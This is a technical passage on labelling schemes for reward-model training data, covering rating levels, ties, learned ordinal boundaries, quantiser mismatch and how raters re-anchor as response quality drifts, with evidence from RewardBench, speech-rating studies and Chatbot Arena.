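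| Labels | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, RewardBench | Llama, RewardBench, hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 0.933 | 0.767 | 0.824 | 0.758 |
| Three levels | 0.936 | 0.802 | 0.858 | 0.762 |
| Five levels | 0.937 | 0.810 | 0.858 | 0.766 |
| Continuous | 0.938 | 0.819 | 0.870 | 0.780 |

On held-out pairs from the same collection, the differences were no larger than chance could explain. On RewardBench, continuous labels beat two-level labels by 5.3 points for Llama, and adding a third level accounted for 3.5 of those points. For Gemma, the third level accounted for 3.4 of the 4.6 points gained, and going from three to five levels added almost nothing. But with the hinge loss, the third level accounted for only 0.4 of the 2.2 points gained, so its advantage seems to depend on the loss function.

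The random rounding explains why the third level could help so much. For a pair with a probability of 65%, a two-level label points the wrong way 35% of the time, while a three-level label is always either correct or a tie. The third level cuts the label's variance from 0.2275 to 0.0525, a larger reduction than averaging four two-level labels would give. Five levels reduce it further, to 0.0225.

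A third option doesn't make people this reliable. In the example with human impressions, 19% of three-level labels still pointed the wrong way. By the earlier calculation for noisy raters, adding a third level helps only about as much as collecting 27% more two-level labels. The experiment shows that a reward model can benefit from less noisy labels, but it doesn't test how much noise people add on a finer scale.

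The results also depend on how far the probabilities were flattened. If one response in a pair has a 98% probability of being preferred, a two-level label is nearly always right, so extra levels can improve little.

### Do ties help?

The soft-label loss for a tied pair is lowest when both responses get the same reward, so ties can keep a reward model from exaggerating small differences. Liu and colleagues tested this by varying the share of ties among 32,768 simulated labels.

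| Share of ties | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.922 | 0.766 | 0.936 | 0.832 |
| 25% | 0.934 | 0.767 | 0.947 | 0.849 |
| 50% | 0.934 | 0.755 | 0.953 | 0.828 |
| 75% | 0.927 | 0.775 | 0.952 | 0.824 |
| 100% | 0.343 | 0.442 | 0.481 | 0.493 |

Including some ties in the training data raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about one point but did not consistently improve results on RewardBench. Training only on ties failed, as expected, because the model can then minimise the loss by giving every response the same reward.

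Ties had a clearer effect on how well the predicted probabilities matched the simulated population. Average cross-entropy, which measures the error in this match, fell from 1.04 without ties to 0.33 with 25% ties for Llama, and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. Reward models trained without ties were badly overconfident, even though they ranked the pairs almost as well as those trained with ties.

In this experiment, each tie replaced a pair with a clear winner. A developer who already has ties is instead choosing whether to use them or discard them. Liu and colleagues expect discarding them to do worse because it leaves fewer pairs, but they didn't test this. Their ties also came from random rounding, so many were pairs on which the simulated population had a clear preference.

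An older way to handle ties, the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, gives a win to the first response with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\lambda e^{r_B}}=\sigma(d-\log\lambda)$$

where *d* is now the reward of A minus that of B. This is ordinal regression with three levels and boundaries at ±log λ. If λ is 2, two equally good responses tie one time in three. Liu and colleagues reject the model partly because developers would have to tune λ, and a five-level version would need more such numbers. That objection is weaker if training learns the boundaries from the data.

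### Learning the boundaries along with the rewards

Afsharrad and colleagues do this for the human labels in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They use seven levels, from −3 to 3, with six boundaries between them. Their HelpSteer2 data has 9,125 pairs, about as many as HelpSteer2-Preference has when pairs that averaged 0 are included, so they seem to have kept these ties.

The symmetric version of the method places matching boundaries, such as those between "slightly better" and "better", equally far from zero in both directions, so training has to learn only three distances. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that this is correct if swapping the two responses reverses the label. An asymmetric version learns all six boundaries separately, so it could account for raters favouring one position. Raters in HelpSteer2-Preference preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, but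 this may be because stronger language models wrote more of the second responses.

If the boundaries are learned and all the reward gaps already lie in the right intervals, training can keep lowering the loss forever by scaling up every reward and boundary together, without changing any prediction. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty on the squared size of the boundaries. Their method needs no hand-picked margins, but someone still has to choose the strength of the penalty, and the best value differed between models and datasets.

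They compared six methods on three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Zephyr). They trained each model separately on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, then tested it on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which measures sensitivity to subtle errors and style. The three models, two datasets and two benchmarks make twelve configurations. The averages and win counts below are calculated from the published overall scores.

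| Method | Average score | Configurations won |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal regression, symmetric | 0.711 | 7 |
| Weights | 0.694 | 2 |
| Margins | 0.691 | 1 |
| All-threshold loss | 0.680 | 1 |
| Ordinal regression, asymmetric | 0.676 | 0 |
| Soft labels | 0.668 | 1 |

The symmetric method was the best overall. It scored highest in four of six configurations on RM-Bench and three of six on RewardBench, and it beat the asymmetric version in ten of the twelve. Soft labels, which Liu and colleagues recommend, had the lowest average, although they beat the symmetric method by 3.9 points on RewardBench when Zephyr was trained on HelpSteer2. Their average may have been low because the values were fixed by hand and didn't fit how these raters used the levels.

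The *all-threshold loss* adds a penalty for every boundary on the wrong side of the reward gap. Its printed formula mistakenly gives "slightly better" in one direction the same loss as a tie. If the training code has the same error, the method's results are worse than they should be.

The comparison with weights and margins is also uncertain. Afsharrad and colleagues tried several strengths of the boundary penalty but describe no similar search for the other methods' margins, weights and probabilities. Weights beat margins by 1.2 points on RewardBench in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, but margins beat weights by 4.5 points in Afsharrad and colleagues' experiment, which used a smaller Llama model trained on HelpSteer2. This reversal suggests that the ranking depends on details of training.

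### Fewer errors than direction alone

All six methods use preference strength, so the main results can't show whether using it helps. To test this, Afsharrad and colleagues compared the symmetric method with ordinary Bradley–Terry training, using Llama and HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the symmetric method made 282 errors, 35% fewer than the 433 made with ordinary training.

This is the strongest result in favour of finer labels, but it doesn't fit the paper's other figures. Making 282 errors in 2,985 pairs means an accuracy of 90.6%, but the same method scores 84.3% in the main results. The main score is an equal average of four categories, and the method scored above 90% in only one of them, so different weights are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The two figures may come from different training runs.

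Afsharrad and colleagues also found that when the reward model preferred the wrong response, the average reward gap was 0.50 with the symmetric method and 3.83 with Bradley–Terry. They conclude that the symmetric method produces a model that is less confident when it is wrong. But the method's penalty on the boundaries also keeps all the rewards small, while ordinary training doesn't limit their size. Dividing every Bradley–Terry reward by eight would remove most of the difference without correcting any errors. A fair comparison would first divide each model's gaps by the overall spread of its rewards.

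### Predicting the strength of a preference

A reward model with learned boundaries can also predict which level a rater will choose. On HelpSteer3 validation data, the symmetric method predicted the exact level for about 55% of pairs and came within one level for about 85%. On the HelpSteer2 test set, the figures were only 29.7% and 72.5%.

HelpSteer3 has several times as many pairs as HelpSteer2, which may explain part of the difference. Its labels also cluster mostly around "better", so a model that correctly predicts which response is preferred will often get the level right too. HelpSteer2's labels cluster in the middle of the scale, where neighbouring levels are easy to confuse.

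Always predicting a tie on HelpSteer2 would be exactly right for about 22% of pairs and within one level for about 55%, based on the label shares that Wang and colleagues report. The symmetric method clearly improves on this baseline, but by less than it appears from the 72.5% figure alone.

Afsharrad and colleagues then took reward models trained with weights, margins or soft labels and added boundaries after training. The best of these models predicted the exact level for 16.1% of pairs and was within one level for 48.7%, which is worse than always predicting a tie. The researchers conclude that the boundaries have to be learned during training. However, the boundaries may have suited new pairs poorly because they were fitted to the training pairs, whose answers the reward models had already learned. Fitting them to pairs held back from training would be a better test.

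### How much does the exact level matter?

In another experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues added noise to the HelpSteer2 labels, either by moving a label one level up or down at random or by replacing it with a random level.

| Share of labels damaged | RewardBench, moved by one level | RewardBench, replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
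| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

Moving every label by one level, up as often as down, did no measurable harm. Afsharrad and colleagues attribute this to the learned boundaries absorbing systematic bias, but these moves introduced no consistent bias to absorb. A simpler explanation is that one-level moves never reverse a preference. "Slightly better" becomes either a tie or "better", and only a tie becomes a preference in a random direction. Accuracy fell steadily when labels were replaced at random, which does reverse preferences.

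If a reward model does equally well after every "better" label is changed to either "slightly better" or "much better", the exact level can't have contributed much to its accuracy. Strength may still be useful, because the changed labels still partly separate weak preferences from strong ones. But this result suggests that a developer should worry more about labels that favor the wrong response than about labels that get the strength wrong.

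The table also gives a rough idea of how much results vary between training runs. The five scores in the middle column have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the damage made no difference, this variation is all chance, and it is almost as large as the 1.8-point lead the symmetric method had over weights in the twelve configurations.

### More levels for simulated robots

The same question about the number of levels arises with pointwise ratings. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with ratings of short clips of their behaviour. A program divided the possible range of reward into equal parts and rated each clip, without error, by the part its true reward fell in.

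For a two-legged walker, more rating levels gave better results, and ratings with five or six levels beat pairwise comparisons. For a four-legged robot, ratings with two or three levels beat pairwise comparisons, and performance fell as the number of levels rose. Each result is an average of ten runs, with 1,000 ratings for the walker and 2,000 for the four-legged robot.

The decline must come from how training used the extra levels, not from lost information. Six evenly spaced levels include all the boundaries of the two- and three-level scales, so a program could convert six-level ratings to either shorter scale without error.

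White and colleagues suspect that the equal spacing is responsible and expect that better boundaries would help, but they didn't test other boundaries in these runs. Their method for learning from the ratings could also be responsible. It sorts the clips by predicted reward and places the boundaries so that each level holds as many clips as the raters assigned to it. If 10% of clips were rated "very bad", the lowest boundary goes just above the bottom 10% of predictions. With more levels, some hold only a few clips, and their boundaries depend on the predicted order of those few.

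### What a test with people would require

None of the three studies, by Liu et al., Afsharrad et al. and Wang et al., had people label the same pairs on scales with different numbers of levels and then trained a reward model on each set of labels. Such an experiment would use different raters for each scale, so that nobody remembers an earlier answer, and would record how long each label takes. It would also have to try several loss functions, since the value of the third level in the simulation changed with the loss.

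The differences between longer scales could be hard to detect. In the simulation, going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for Llama. If exactly one of two reward models is right on 8% of a benchmark's pairs, the benchmark needs about 5,000 pairs for a 0.8-point gap to reach two standard errors, and RewardBench has 2,985. Scores also vary between training runs. If their standard deviation were 1.5 points, each scale would need nearly 30 runs to detect the same gap, though the Llama runs in the simulation varied much less.

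A cheaper alternative is to collect labels once on a seven-level scale and merge some levels before training. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they compared weighted and direction-only training, and the extra detail improved results by about one point. Merging can't show whether people who see only two options would decide faster or make fewer mistakes.

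## What happens when the quality of the rated material drifts?

After training a language model on one batch of ratings, developers usually ask people to rate the new model's responses. If the training worked, these responses are better than the ones the scale was designed for. *Quality drift* is a change like this in the distribution of true quality among the rated items. Quality can also drift down, for example when users start asking harder questions.

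A rater who has read excellent responses all week may also become stricter about what counts as "good". This is an example of *re-anchoring*, a shift in a rater's boundaries in response to the items they have recently seen.

### Different causes, identical labels

Suppose raters start with the five-level Lloyd–Max scale for normally distributed quality, which has boundaries at ±0.382 and ±1.244 standard deviations of perceived quality. A change in the responses and a change in the boundaries can then produce exactly the same label counts:

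| Shares of levels 1 to 5 | A change in the responses that explains them | A change in the boundaries that explains them |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2%, 7.1%, 18.5%, 32.8%, 40.4% | the average rose by one standard deviation | all four moved down by one standard deviation |
| 0.6%, 21.6%, 55.5%, 21.6%, 0.6% | the spread halved | all four moved twice as far from the middle |

Stable counts are just as ambiguous. If the responses improve by one standard deviation and raters raise every boundary by the same amount, the share of responses at each level stays the same despite the improvement.

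### A better batch on an unchanged scale

The shares in the first row come from measuring each boundary from the new average. The top boundary, at 1.244, is 0.244 above the new average, and 40.4% of a normal distribution lies above that point. The next boundary, at 0.382, is 0.618 below the new average and has 73.2% of responses above it, so level 4 holds 73.2 − 40.4, or 32.8%. The other two boundaries have 91.7% and 98.8% of responses above them, and the same subtraction gives the remaining shares.

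The squares of the five shares sum to 0.31, so the scale separates 69% of pairs, down from 77% before the change. After a rise of two standard deviations, the top level holds 77.5% of responses. That level alone contributes 0.60 of the new 0.63 sum of squares, so the scale separates only 37% of pairs.

| Rise in average quality | Share at the top level | Pairs separated | Distortion, original coded values | Distortion, refitted coded values |
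|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 77% | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 75% | 0.101 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 40% | 69% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 78% | 37% | 0.79 | 0.44 |

If response quality rises by half a standard deviation, the ratings lose little information, so a scale doesn't need a new design after every small update to the model. The loss then grows faster as more responses fall above the last boundary. Even when each level is coded with the best value, one rating from a rater with a reliability of 0.64 preserves 59% of the variance in true quality on the original batch, 54% after a rise of one standard deviation and 36% after two.

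### What comparisons cancel

In a graded comparison, a rise of one unit in both responses makes no difference:

$$(\theta_A+1)-(\theta_B+1)=\theta_A-\theta_B$$

A comparison scale can therefore stay the same while the model improves, if both responses improve equally, but its labels then carry no information about the improvement. Some platforms recover a little of that information by splitting the tie option in two. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, users who don't prefer either response choose between "both good" and "both bad".

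Comparison ratings still change when the spread of quality narrows. Suppose perceived differences are normally distributed and the five levels run from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", with Lloyd–Max boundaries. If the standard deviation halves and the boundaries stay fixed, the middle level goes from covering ±0.382 standard deviations to covering ±0.765. Its share of pairs rises from 30% to 56%, and almost no pairs are rated "much better" in either direction. A developer who discards the middle level now keeps 44% of pairs instead of 70%, so each usable pair costs 58% more.

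These figures assume that rater error shrinks along with the differences in quality. If comparisons had a reliability of 0.64 and the error stays the same size, halving the spread of true differences raises the share of ratings at the middle level only to 40%. The labels then look better than they are, because reliability has dropped to 0.31 and raters forced to pick a side would pick the worse response in 31% of pairs, up from 20%.

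Rater error may fall somewhat when responses are alike, because raters have less to weigh up. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analyses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. Related models tied more often than unrelated ones (44% for versions of the same model, against 35%). But when people chose a winner, votes between related models were 1.12 to 1.37 times as decisive as votes between unrelated ones, depending on how the models were related.

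A developer can also choose responses that differ more. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) generated 50 responses per question from each of many models. The responses were often similar or repetitive, so the study aimed to select 15 distinct ones per question for people to rate. Responses selected this way vary more, but they no longer represent what the models usually write.

### Quantiser mismatch

Engineers met the same problem when a quantiser designed for one speaker or signal had to process another. Robert Gray and Lee Davisson analysed it in 1975 under the name *quantizer mismatch*. One way to limit the damage is to match every response in the new batch with one in the old batch, so that the partners are as close in quality as possible. Let *W* be the root mean squared distance between partners, known as the Wasserstein distance. A quantiser that always uses the nearest coded value does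 at least as well as one that gives each new response its partner's coded value, so the mean squared errors satisfy

$$\sqrt{D_{\text{new}}}\le\sqrt{D_{\text{old}}}+W$$

*Blind-Adaptive Quantizers* (2024) uses a similar inequality to argue that error grows with the distance between the distributions, but the inequality gives only an upper limit. When quality rises by one standard deviation, the limit on squared error is 1.65, while the five-level scale's actual squared error is 0.18. The actual error is much smaller because most of the improved responses move to a higher level that fits them well.

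For long scales there is a more exact result, due to Bucklew and described in *Entropy Density and Mismatch in High-Rate Scalar Quantization with Renyi Entropy Constraint* (2011). It extends the formula behind the cube-root rule to a quantiser designed for the wrong distribution. For a normal distribution whose average moves by μ standard deviations, the error grows by a factor of

$$e^{\mu^2}$$

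The formula gives an error growth factor of 1.28 for a drift of half a standard deviation and 2.72 for a drift of one. The five-level scale's actual error, with its original coded values, grows by factors of 1.27 and 2.31, so the formula works well for small drifts. At two standard deviations, the formula gives 55, but the true factor is about 10.

If only the spread changes, to σ times the design value, the same formula gives a loss relative to a redesigned scale of

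$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2\sqrt{3-2\sigma^2}}$$

Halving the spread makes this factor 2.5. It becomes infinite when the spread reaches about 1.22 times the design value, because too many values then fall beyond the last boundaries. *Source Coding, Large Deviations, and Approximate Pattern Matching* similarly finds, for a different kind of code, that underestimating the variance does more harm than overestimating it. With only five levels, the asymmetry almost vanishes. The distortion is 0.20 if the spread halves and 0.21 if it doubles.

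*Generative Decompression* (Khosravirad, Alkhateeb and van de Voorde, 2026) examines how much refitting the coded values helps when the boundaries can't move, as in transmitters that can't be redesigned. In simulations with 2 to 16 levels, recalculating each interval mean from the new distribution reduced the error by up to nearly 60% when the average moved by two standard deviations. On the five-level scale, the reduction is 44%.

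The benefit of refitting the coded values depends on how the quality has changed. Khosravirad and colleagues also tried a distribution with the same average and spread as the design but heavier tails. With four levels, refitting the coded values reduced the error by 6%, and redesigning the boundaries as well reduced it by 8%. With 16 levels, the figures were 17% and 42%. A short scale therefore gains little from new boundaries when only the shape changes. A rise in average quality is a bigger problem for a short scale, because refitting the coded values removes less than a quarter of the distortion added by a rise of one standard deviation.

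### Quantisers that adapt

An *adaptive quantiser* avoids most of this loss by rescaling itself to recent data. In a design that N. S. Jayant of Bell Laboratories published in 1973, the step size depends on the last level sent. An end level suggests that the signal has gone beyond the scale's range, so the steps get wider. Any other level makes them slightly narrower.

Suppose the steps widen by 21% after each value that falls on an end level and narrow by 5% after any other value. The two adjustments balance when about 21% of values fall on the end levels, which is their combined share in the five-level Lloyd–Max design. If the signal's spread doubles, more values reach the end levels, and the steps widen until the share falls back to about 21%. This rule adjusts only to the spread, so a drifting average would need another rule to move the centre.

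The receiver in Jayant's design can always decode the signal because it applies the sender's rule to the same sequence of levels to recover the step width at each moment. It therefore decodes a "4" sent before a rescaling and a "4" sent after it to different values. Raters who rescale leave no record of the change, so their 4s from March and June look identical, and the developer has to work out afterwards whether the boundaries moved.

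### How raters re-anchor

Allen Parducci's *range-frequency theory*, developed in the 1960s, predicts how people adjust. It describes a rating as a compromise between two tendencies. One is to give each level an equal part of the range between the worst and best items. The other is to use every level equally often. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983), in *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment*, give the formula, which for a scale from 1 to 5 becomes

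$$\text{rating}=1+4\left[w\,F(s)+(1-w)\,s\right]$$

Here *s* is the item's position between the worst item in the batch (0) and the best (1), *F(s)* is the share of items below it, and *w* is the weight on equal use of the levels.

Suppose the wine response lies 60% of the way up the range, and *w* is 0.5. In a weak batch, 85% of the other responses are below it, so the predicted rating is 1 + 4 × (0.425 + 0.3), or 3.9. In a strong batch with the same range, 35% are below it, and the predicted rating for the same response drops to 2.9. If the strong batch also has no responses in the bottom 40% of the old range, the wine response is a third of the way up the new range, and its predicted rating drops to 2.4.

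The theory leaves open how quickly raters forget earlier batches, which determines how soon their boundaries follow the drift.

Mellers and Birnbaum asked 160 students at the University of Illinois to rate the performance of imaginary students on nine levels from "very very bad" to "very very good". Most participants saw two exam scores for each imaginary student. One group rated a class of mostly weak students and another rated a class of mostly strong ones, with the same 40 imaginary students included in both classes. Participants rated these 40 higher in the weak class.

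The researchers then estimated the impression behind each rating, letting the relationship between impressions and ratings differ between the two classes. The estimated impressions were almost identical in both. This suggests that the other items people rate affect where they put the boundaries between ratings, but not their impression of each item. If so, a developer who can measure the new boundaries can correct for the shift.

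Subtracting a constant would not undo the effect, because participants spread their ratings out in the part of the range where most of the class lay. The same difference between two weak students therefore produced a larger gap in ratings in the weak class than in the strong one, and the reverse was true for strong students. Lloyd–Max design similarly puts levels closer together where most of the material lies.

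*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a more recent conference abstract, reports that changing how often blue appeared shifted where people drew the line between colours, as range-frequency theory predicts. When 90% of the colours came from one category, people's judgements of how similar colours were also changed, even though they didn't have to name any category. If context affects how different two items seem, direct comparisons aren't fully protected from it either.

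These results also matter for safety filtering. The abstract builds on a 2018 study by David Levari and colleagues, in which people began to call purple dots blue as blue ones became rare. As a model becomes safer, raters looking for dangerous responses might similarly start to flag milder ones, so the model would seem to have stopped improving.

### The same recordings in better company

The clearest evidence of re-anchoring on a five-level scale comes from ratings of synthetic speech. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) started from a test in which 304 listeners had rated 187 speech systems, a few of which were recordings of real people. Cooper and Yamagishi then ran four new tests, using the top 50%, 25%, 12% and 6% of those systems. Two hundred native English speakers rated the samples from "very bad" to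 "very good", each in only one test.

In the original test, no sample from the top 11 systems received a 1. When listeners heard only those 11 systems, many samples received a 1. The lowest-rated of the 11 lost 1.28 points, and the largest loss in each of the other new tests was between 0.89 and 1.11 points. The largest gain in any of the new tests was 0.15 points.

Listeners didn't re-anchor completely. When they heard only the best 11 systems, they still chose high levels more often than low ones. In the five-level example, if quality rose by one standard deviation and the boundaries moved up by half of that, the average rating would rise from 3.0 to 3.55, instead of to 4.04 with fixed boundaries. The labels would then show only about half of the improvement.

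Cooper and Yamagishi did not repeat the full test with new listeners, so some of the fall may come from differences between the two groups. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall of 1.28 points, because with about 300 ratings per system and a typical standard deviation of one point, the standard error of an average is only around 0.06.

Other speech tests have found similar results. Cooper and Yamagishi describe a study in which people re-rated three systems from a 2013 competition alongside four modern ones. The old systems scored a full point lower than before but kept their order. Published scores for one well-known system, Tacotron 2, fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Those tests used different listeners, sentences and versions of the system, so the decline may have several causes.

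Re-anchoring also made the top systems easier to tell apart, because listeners who moved their boundaries could use levels that would otherwise have gone unused. Among the top 11 systems, the original test found only 2 statistically significant differences in 55 pairs, while the narrowest new test found 25 with only slightly more ratings per system. But re-anchoring makes scores harder to compare over time, because a 3 from the later test can indicate better speech than a 4 from the earlier one.

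### Evidence from preference collection

Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023) is an early public account of preference labels changing over successive batches. Meta collected 14 weekly batches of comparisons, with 5,561 in the first and 249,356 in the last, and sampled responses from newer versions of the model over time. The share of comparisons rated "negligibly better / unsure" grew strongly, while the share rated "significantly better" declined. Meta attributes this shift to raters finding it harder to choose between two good responses.

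Either the differences between responses must have become smaller, or raters must have become more reluctant to report them. An equal rise in the quality of all responses wouldn't produce this pattern by itself, because it cancels out in a comparison. Better models could have made the differences smaller if responses were approaching the best that raters could recognise. But Meta also asked for more complex prompts over time and brought in more raters, and the average response grew from 159 to 259 tokens (pieces of words). Whatever the cause, raters can't have fully re-anchored to the smaller differences, because the share of ratings at each level would then have stayed the same.

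Drift in the rated material also affects how developers should read their test results. Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with raters on 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% and 60.9% of pairs at the two middle preference strengths, and 54.7% of "negligibly better / unsure" pairs. If a test set moved from equal shares of the four strengths to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, from strongest to weakest, accuracy would drop from 66% to 62% even if the reward model stayed the same.

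Newer data from Chatbot Arena confirm that close contests produce more ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, and 21.1% among those that were nearly equal. Finding the better model in such a close pair would take thousands of judgements, however the analyst counts the ties. These figures compare pairs of models, so they suggest what would happen if models converged but don't show a trend over time.

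There is some evidence that Arena's voters have become stricter. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines a rise in "both are bad" votes, which made up 17.0% of all votes in the period studied. It treats such a vote as a sign that neither answer met the voter's threshold. It tests how much of the rise comes from measured changes in the prompts, models and interface, and attributes the rest to the voters. That attribution is less certain, because users may have asked harder questions in ways the measurements missed.

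The interface can affect scores a good deal. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* identifies a new feature as a main contributor to changes in models' scores. The feature let users ask a follow-up question after voting, and both models in the next round saw the previous winner's response. A developer who looked only at the scores could have mistaken the feature's effect for a change in quality or taste.

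Ratings can crowd into the top level because of the judge rather than the quality of the material. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several language models scored the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. The two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale, while the two Qwen3 models, especially the larger one, put most solutions near 10.

### Keeping ratings comparable

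The most direct way to detect re-anchoring is to mix old responses, or *anchor items*, into each new batch. Suppose quality has risen by one standard deviation and raters have raised their boundaries by half that much. The new batch averages 3.55, but old responses that used to average 3.0 now average 2.45. The share of old responses at the top level has dropped from 11% to 4%, which puts the top boundary at 1.74 standard deviations above the old average quality instead of 1.24. In the new batch, 23% of responses lie above this boundary, so the batch's average quality must be 1.0 standard deviation above the old average, which is the full improvement.

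The graded response model and its relatives can do this for all the boundaries at once. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a version of this method to ratings of hateful comments. It built a scale from human ratings, then held each comment's position on that scale fixed and estimated how severe nine language models were as raters. All nine rated comments as hateful more readily than the median person did. The same method could place this month's raters on last month's scale.

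Anchor items measure re-anchoring but don't reliably prevent it. Cooper and Yamagishi cite a speech test in which listeners heard a reference and fixed anchor samples, but scores still shifted with the proportion of good and bad samples. Comparing raters with each other isn't enough either. *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) estimates each rater's bias from the average score of everyone else who rated the same samples, so its method can't detect a change if all the raters become stricter together.

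Anchors require little extra rating at first. If raters' error is like that of the person who rated the wine response, rating 72 anchors once before and once after a shift estimates its size with a standard error of about 0.1 standard deviations, ignoring rounding. But anchors become less useful over time because raters may remember them, the facts in them may go out of date, and once nearly all of them fall on the lowest levels, they provide little information about the top boundaries. The developer must then replace them with newer responses, and the errors of successive links accumulate. After 14 such links, a standard error of 0.1 grows to 0.37.

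Comparing every response with one *fixed reference response* per question also keeps new ratings comparable with old ones, and it cancels the rater's general severity. However, it brings back the saturation that comparisons were meant to avoid. If the reference was as good as the average response at the start, then after quality rises by two standard deviations, 78% of new responses are "much better" than it. References are also an inefficient way to choose between two new responses, because each response's comparison with the reference adds its own error. Matching the precision of direct comparison takes four times as many judgements.

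Developers can instead refit the boundaries and coded values separately for each batch. This keeps the ranking within a batch, needs no extra ratings, and suits training on pairs from the same batch. It is risky when developers pool the batches. If a developer assumes that every batch has an average quality of 0, and the model has improved by two standard deviations, an average new response gets the same value as an average old one, although it is better than 98% of the old responses. For Llama 3, Meta trained its reward model on all the preference data available in each round, so it pooled labels from different periods. Meta used the preference strengths mainly to decide which pairs to keep, so a shift in the boundaries would have changed that selection.

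When most responses have reached the top level, the scale needs new levels at the top. In the five-level example after a rise of two standard deviations, adding a boundary at 2.11 raises the share of separated pairs from 37% to 66%, and adding another at 2.97 raises it to 76%. The old data remain comparable if raters keep the old boundaries in place, because merging the new levels gives back the old top level. But range-frequency theory predicts that raters will spread their answers over the longer scale and move the old boundaries too, so the new levels should be introduced with a set of anchor items. Adding levels also can't add detail to the labels already collected, and the lowest two levels now hold only 1% of responses.

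Another way to extend the top of the range is to edit the response the rater chose. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes Meta's preference data, some of which rank three responses, with the edited version first, the chosen response second and the rejected one last. Editing creates a visible difference even when both original responses are good, but writing the improvement takes longer than choosing a level.
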